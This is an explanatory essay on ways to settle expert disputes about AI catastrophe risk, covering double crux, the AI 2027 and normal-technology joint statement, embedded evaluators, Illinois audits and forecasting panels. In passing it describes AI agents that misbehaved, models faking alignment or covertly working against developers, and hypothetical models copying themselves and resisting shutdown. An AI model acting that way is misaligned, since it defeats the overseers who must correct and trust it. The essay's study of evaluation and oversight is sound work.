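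Even a clear result would settle only why these agents misbehaved, not whether AI will cause human extinction. The method also requires opponents to share some standard of evidence. Kahneman admits that he accepts challenges to his theories only from experiments done his way. An expert who thinks that no test of present systems provides evidence about superintelligence would have nothing to agree to at step two. The 2023 collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts tried to avoid this problem by asking participants to forecast and persuade instead of experimenting, but the two groups disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start.

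### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning, developed double crux, a procedure for two people who want to find out why they disagree. They first state the disagreement precisely enough that either could turn out to be wrong. Each then lists their own cruxes, which are beliefs that, if proved false, would change their mind about the main question. They compare lists and look for a shared crux that one accepts and the other rejects. If they find one, they drop the original question and investigate that claim. If they cannot settle it, they look for the cruxes behind their views on that claim.

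The main difference from a debate is that each person looks for weak points in their own position. Refuting an opponent's weakest argument achieves little if her opinion never depended on it.

In an invented example, Dana is an expert concerned about AI risk and Erik is a sceptic. They discover that they disagree about whether AI, once it can do AI research without people, will quickly get past obstacles outside the laboratory, such as slow institutions and the need for real-world testing.

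| | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 80% | 5% |
| Risk of catastrophe if B is true | 30% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe if B is false | 2% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk | 24% | 1.1% |

Dana's overall figure is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%, and Erik calculates his the same way with his own numbers. If they learned that B was true, Dana's estimate would be 30% and Erik's 20%, and much of their disagreement would disappear. If they learned that B was false, Dana's estimate would fall to 2%. That would still be 20 times Erik's, but both would consider the risk small. By contrast, next year's score on a mathematics test might interest them both without changing either estimate.

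The dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* has run into the difficulty that double crux is meant to overcome. Scott Alexander's crux is whether AI will improve itself, but this is not a crux for Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, as they explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the reply to *AI as Normal Technology* as predicting that, within two to ten years, self-improvement will produce models able to overcome the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

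If the two sides went one step further, they would arrive at something close to B. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in a passage they later quoted in the notes to the joint statement, that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. Whether it will is therefore at least a partial crux for them.

The next task would be to find evidence about B that might arrive soon. A reader of the joint statement suggests asking whether an AI could learn to handle complicated travel bookings from 10 examples instead of 10,000. If AI systems learned many unfamiliar jobs from so few examples, Narayanan and Kapoor would have less reason to expect the need for real-world feedback to slow progress. If systems that did most AI research still needed thousands of real attempts at each new job, that would be a reason to expect a slower transition than *AI 2027* forecasts.

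Double crux can fail even between honest people, and the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. An opinion may rest on twenty considerations, so that losing any one of them would not change it. People may also misjudge their own cruxes, as Kahneman and Treisman did when they sincerely agreed on what would refute them. Kahneman thought people often believe their reasons because they already believe the conclusion. He retracted a chapter of his book after other researchers discredited the studies behind it, then noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all.

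### When the crux is what one's own side thinks

In the 2023 collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Suppose Dana would worry less if her colleagues in AI safety did, and Erik would worry more if other superforecasters did. These are different cruxes, because Dana's colleagues becoming calmer would not change Erik's mind, and Dana already thinks the superforecasters are looking at the wrong past cases.

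Neither crux gives them anything to investigate about AI, either. They could poll the two groups, but the groups consist of people like them. Each superforecaster might truthfully say that a change of opinion among the others would persuade him, but if they all wait for the others to become worried, none will, whatever the evidence.

Dana and Erik could instead focus on trust. Dana might ask Erik what would make him rely more on METR's reports about dangerous behaviour in AI systems. If he answers that METR would have to find less danger, she learns only that he trusts people who agree with him. A condition is more useful if alarming and reassuring reports could both meet it. For example, he might say he would trust METR more if it published its predictions before each evaluation and they usually came true, or if it released every result, including the dull ones.

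Erik can ask the same about superforecasters. Dana might say she would trust their judgement of AI more if they beat AI researchers over the next two years on questions about AI that both groups had chosen. She and Erik now have two conditions they can check without first settling the question of extinction.

Dana and Erik might even find a double crux about trust. Dana suspects that companies hide bad behaviour, while Erik suspects that they advertise it. A random sample of records would help to expose either, so both might trust a company's account of an incident more if outsiders could pick records at random and trace them to their source, as the METR and Redwood reviewers did with 100 of the agents' messages.

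Even if the condition Erik set is met, he may raise a new objection, for the same reason that Treisman did. He may also come to trust METR's measurements completely and still doubt that they show anything about superintelligence. In that case, Dana and Erik would have learned that their remaining disagreement is about theory, not METR's honesty.

### The joint statement of November 2025

Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought the two teams together after talking with their members at several events. At one of these, a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Carlini, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft, which Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised until they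 were satisfied that it represented their views.

The result, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists eleven agreements. Several depend on the idea of *strong AGI*, defined there as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and co-operate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both teams accept | What they leave open |
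|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads fairly gradually | Whether this stops being true somewhat before strong AGI arrives |
| Strong AGI within a decade | It would not be a normal technology | Whether it will happen |
| Tests of AI's abilities | AI may beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores show about real work |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it or should rely on it alone | Whether other controls would hold superhuman AI |
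| Critical systems | Current AI should not control them | Whether much safer AI ever should |
| Rapid self-improvement in secret | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether self-improvement would be rapid at all |

They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that its spread through the economy is generally good. They think that in 2029 AI may still fail at simple chores such as booking a flight, and that strong AGI will probably not arrive before then. They want governments to build expertise in AI and to require more openness from its developers, with independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers.

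The first agreement is the one most clearly limited to the period before strong AGI. Both teams could easily sign it because AI that cannot yet do everything people do will, almost by definition, leave people with work to do. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many readers find their thesis nearly tautological. The teams also understand strong AGI differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on a system's environment as well as the system, and that nobody could build it solely in a laboratory. If it arrived within ten years, they would think their framework had failed, whereas the *AI 2027* team would think events had gone roughly as expected.

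Some of the other agreements are weaker than they sound. The authors call it "possible" that AI will soon beat experts on existing tests, and say that none of them would be very surprised if AI still could not book flights reliably in 2029. Two forecasters can both call an event possible when one gives it a 15% chance and the other 85%. If the authors had each published their probabilities, readers could have seen how much of the agreement was only verbal.

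The policy agreements are harder to dismiss as agreement in wording only, because a legislator could turn many of them into clear rules, such as a requirement that developers admit independent auditors. Both teams could support these agreements because they don't depend on when strong AGI arrives.

The long-run disagreement remained large. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. None of the eleven points includes a probability of catastrophe.

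The *AI 2027* authors have kept publishing forecasts since then. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI able to replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in spring 2028. That milestone falls short of strong AGI, so he can still hold that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, but on his timetable the teams' near-term agreement may not last much longer. The two teams also said in the statement that they were working together on measurements to show early which of the two futures was approaching. These measurements could do more to resolve the dispute than the list of agreements, provided the teams commit to how they will interpret the results before seeing them.

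### What observers gain when neither side moves

Kahneman accepts that adversarial collaboration seldom changes the opponents' minds, but he thinks it is worthwhile because other people are watching. When evidence goes against a theory, its defenders may improve it or just make excuses for it, and he thinks outsiders eventually see which they are doing, even if the defenders do not. His example is the collapse of research on *behavioural priming*, which included the claim that thinking about old age makes people walk more slowly. The researchers never conceded, but graduate students learned not to stake their careers on the subject.

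Observers can use the map of the AI dispute in a similar way, even though Kokotajlo and Narayanan still disagree. A legislator who reads the joint statement can support independent audits without deciding which team is right about 2035. A research funder can see that the teams disagree about how far test scores predict useful work, and can pay for studies of that question.

But the map covers only the views of the people who drew it. The five who spoke for the two teams were already on good terms, and the map includes neither LeCun's dismissal of the risk nor Soares's estimate of over 50%. People following the research on priming also had years to see the replication results. A government deciding whether to let a company automate its own research may have to act before B is settled, and will then need its own estimate of B.

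## Procedures that let a third party vouch for the evidence

Adversarial collaboration requires opponents to work together. If they won't, somebody else can examine the evidence, and the opponents only need to trust that person's report. This could make the evidence more persuasive. Bob needed 58 alarming reports to pass 50%, but only three from a source he trusted completely. Outside examination would not change Ann's and Bob's priors, or anyone's theory of how AI will develop.

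### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing access much like an employee's. These *embedded evaluators* would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank supervisor answers to the state, while an AI company can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement.

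The proposal mainly addresses access. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the outside reviewers arrived late and depended on records that OpenAI gave them. An evaluator who already works on site can look for incidents that nobody has announced. The proposal also partly addresses the suspicion that companies publish only what suits them, provided the evaluator is free to publish the rest.

Anthropic committed to the plan immediately. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending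 to be aligned.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR has reached the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the company's account of chemical and biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

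Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Amodei's commitment, including the employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

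The terms for Apollo's team differ a good deal from METR's at Anthropic:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share what they would tell a colleague who works on alignment risk | Staff on an approved list; substantive talks with others must involve OpenAI |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
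| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may publicly dispute | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that colleagues reran a safety test until the model passed. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or the team found separate proof. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. These rights help outsiders judge how far to rely on a report by letting its authors disclose what they could not see.

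Critics say the arrangement falls far short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. She thinks this access matters because employees tell evaluators what their evaluations are missing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine has a stake in the matter because its parent company is suing OpenAI, but readers can check most of its points against the published terms.

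Zvi Mowshowitz is more welcoming in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, where he calls the four partners credible and their investigations valuable. But he points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first job on Amodei's list. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

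Employees may hesitate to talk even to an approved evaluator. Some weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, Balesni reports that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which reduces what an evaluator can learn from them.

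Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR says on its website that it accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It recently raised commitments of around $71 million, which makes it less dependent on any one company's goodwill. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm that is also evaluating its models, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators argue that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

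There is some evidence that METR will contradict a company that cooperates with it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discussed whether models up to Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR's reviewers judged in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and the reviewers thought the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall risk. METR (2026) published two versions of the review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

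METR criticised the company's argument and expected changes, which is a better sign of independence than approval would have been. But nobody seems to have tested whether such reviews change the estimates of sceptics or concerned experts. A sceptic could also say that METR has merely found another company insufficiently worried. To persuade him that it is impartial, METR would sometimes have to report that a company had exaggerated a danger.

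*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A law could stop companies from withdrawing an evaluator's access after a bad report. It could also stop them from choosing their own evaluators, although the law that has gone furthest so far leaves that choice to them.

### Audits required by law

In 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, the software company Airia (2026) reports, and it covers developers that make the most powerful models and have revenue above $500 million. Legislators on both sides of the dispute about extinction could support it, because requiring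 audits didn't mean taking a position on how large the risk is.

Each of these developers must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. Each must also hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, says the auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but don't require an audit.

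The audit therefore addresses the suspicion that companies skip the precautions they promise, but not the suspicion that those precautions are inadequate. If a company's framework promises a single weak test for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company keeps its promise by running that test. Akerman, another law firm, compares the Act to securities law, which requires companies to disclose what they are selling and leaves buyers to judge it.

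McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that, under the independence rules, the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other apart from the fee, and the fee may not depend on the result. A firm with a joint business like Accenture's might well fail that test. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

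Auditors will see more than the public will. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the developer then has to publish only a "high-level summary" within 30 days. No state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward (DLA Piper, 2026). A critic who distrusts the company will therefore receive the company's own summary of an audit by a firm it hired. METR's right to publish its own findings about Anthropic gives such a critic more information.

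It is too early to say whether the law will change anyone's mind, because the first audits are more than a year away. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has argued that the necessary auditors and methods don't yet exist, Tech Jacks Solutions reports. That worry is fair now but less persuasive for an audit in 2028. A larger difficulty is that experts haven't agreed on what a sound test for a scheming AI looks like, whereas accountants can check a company's books against long-established rules.

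### A panel that reports disagreement

An evaluator or auditor examines one company, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts, reviews the research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them. The report grew out of the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and the British government provides its secretariat. Over thirty countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes into the final text.

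The procedure is meant for readers who cannot tell whether a scientist's summary of the evidence is fair. A one-sided account should be harder to publish if specialists from many countries and schools of thought have read the drafts. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included both Hinton and Narayanan, who disagree sharply about AI risk. Neither necessarily endorsed every sentence, but each could object if a draft misrepresented his position.

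The writers say when experts disagree. The 2025 edition reports that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, others consider it likely, and a third group thinks it only modestly likely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition also says opinion on this question is widely divided. Reporting the disagreement is more honest than presenting an artificial consensus, but "some experts" could mean three people or half the field. A reader can learn much more about the division from the quartiles of the AI Impacts survey, 1% and 25%, even with the survey's low response rate. The writers could include such figures, or ask the advisers to publish their own estimates beside the text.

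Bengio's role as chairman invites an objection about balance. He is one of the best-known concerned experts and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, so a sceptic may expect him to frame the questions to favour concern. His scientific standing does not answer this objection, because LeCun shared a Turing Award with him and reads the evidence quite differently. Those who, like Melanie Mitchell, think talk of extinction distracts people from present harms may also object to the subject matter. The 2026 edition concentrates on emerging risks from the most capable systems, which may seem partisan to a reader who thinks bias and surveillance are the urgent problems.

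Governments choose the advisers, which protects the panel from company influence but not from political pressure. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*. American officials who distrust international bodies now have another reason to ignore it. There seems to be no study of whether reading either edition changes people's estimates of the risk, though one would be easy to run.

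### Asking the same forecasters again

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tests whether people who speak confidently about AI's future are good at predicting it. The institute recruits computer scientists, AI company staff, economists and policy specialists, and asks them questions about AI in regular rounds over several years. Superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Participants explain their forecasts, and the institute can score each one once the outcome is known.

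The 2022 tournament collected forecasts over a few months, but a standing panel can keep collecting them and record when people change their minds. If the experts who were most surprised by AI's progress in mathematics then raised their estimates of the risk, that would be evidence that technical results change opinions. If they changed only their forecasts about mathematics, it would suggest that their estimates of the risk depend on something else.

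In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

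The superforecasters' date is three years earlier than the experts', which is some evidence against the idea that superforecasters give low estimates of extinction because they expect AI to stay weak. This is not conclusive, because the dates don't account for the chance that such AI never arrives this century, and the two groups may differ about that. But it is consistent with the 2023 collaboration, in which the two sides also agreed more about AI's abilities than about the danger.

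The institute chooses the participants and writes the questions. One of its main funders has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. Someone who shares LeCun's opinion of effective altruists might therefore distrust those choices. They have less reason to distrust the scores, because anyone can compare a dated forecast with what happened. However, the scores will take years to accumulate and will mostly cover benchmarks, revenue and jobs. A sceptic who comes to trust the experts' near-term forecasts may still see no reason to trust their predictions for 2100.

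### Agreeing in advance what a result would mean

The procedures so far supply evidence, but people can still dispute what should follow from it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora, Choi and colleagues, including Narayanan, 2024) proposes that researchers and policymakers draw up a blueprint that attaches a policy to each of a set of conditions, such as a model having a specified ability or AI having caused a specified harm. People who disagree about how likely a condition is could still agree on the policy for it.

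Suppose a rule barred companies from deploying a model internally once an independent evaluator had shown that the model could copy itself to outside computers and resist attempts to switch it off. A concerned expert would support the rule because he expects it to matter. A sceptic who sees a 2% chance that any model will meet the condition by 2030 would give up very little by agreeing, though he would lose more if the test often raised false alarms. The two would therefore mostly argue about the test, which is more useful than arguing about the probability of extinction.

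In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that demanding evidence before acting can become a way to delay indefinitely, as it did for the tobacco companies. They also argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies decide what to disclose and because researchers study familiar, easily measured harms more than new or diffuse ones. A high standard of proof would then lead governments to systematically neglect some risks, whatever their size.

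"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes that governments start with rules that produce evidence. It lists fifteen goals for such rules, including requiring developers to document their models, report incidents and give outside researchers access. A government can justify these rules even if it thinks the risk is small, because it otherwise has no way to find out whether it is right.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. In their later paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025), Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to generate evidence actively, for instance by protecting independent researchers from legal threats. Neither group thinks that a lack of evidence shows a lack of danger. They still disagree about how much a government should restrict developers before the evidence arrives. A blueprint of conditions can't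 settle that, because someone has to choose the conditions. A rule that waits for proof will take effect too late if the first sign that a model can escape control is its escape. Sceptics will say that a threshold low enough to avoid this assumes the danger it is supposed to detect.

There is little evidence yet that such advance agreements hold, and events have not clearly tested the one the 2023 sceptics made. A blueprint would also need someone to announce that a condition had been met, and both sides would have to accept the verdict.

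### Who chooses the third party

All these procedures depend on people trusting the third party. METR can examine more of Anthropic's work than almost any other outsider, but sceptics who think safety researchers have an agenda will discount its findings, and so will critics who think it is too close to the companies. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute can more easily escape the charge of closeness to the companies than the charge of having an agenda, and people who distrust governments will discount its findings too.

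Pollution auditing provides good evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factory.

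AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, which would give evaluators one less reason to be lenient. But random assignment would not satisfy opponents who distrust everyone on the list. In commercial arbitration, each party names one arbitrator and those two choose a third. Concerned experts and sceptics could similarly each name an evaluator for a particular question, such as whether the July agents would attack outsiders in well-designed exercises, and the two evaluators could pick a colleague to lead the team. OpenAI or Anthropic would have to admit the chosen evaluators, subject to security checks.

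It is not obvious who would name the evaluators. Neither side has a membership or a leader, and a sceptic whom other sceptics consider too accommodating would lend the team little credibility. The most dismissive sceptics may refuse to take part at all, since by naming an evaluator they would be conceding that the question deserves an answer. Opponents could also use a veto to block every competent candidate. Few people know enough about frontier models to do this work, and most of them have worked for an AI company or a safety organisation.

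Even if two experts choose an evaluator together, their shared trust in it might not last beyond the first surprising result. Suppose Ann and Bob are each 80% sure that their chosen evaluator is reliable, and it reports danger. If an unreliable evaluator would behave like the unreliable laboratory, Ann's estimate that the systems pursue harmful goals rises from 25% to 55%, while Bob's rises from 1% to only 3.6%. Her trust in the evaluator drops to 60%. His drops further, to 35%, because he found the result harder to believe.

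They could protect the evaluator's credibility by first testing it on cases with known answers. Engineers might prepare four systems, two of them deliberately made harmful, and ask the evaluator to identify the harmful ones. If it got all four right, Bob's trust in it would rise from 80% to 99%. The alarming report would then lower his trust only to 93%, and his estimate of the danger would reach about 8%. He could still object that a planted flaw is easier to find than one that arose in training, so he and Ann would need to agree beforehand that the four systems were a fair test.
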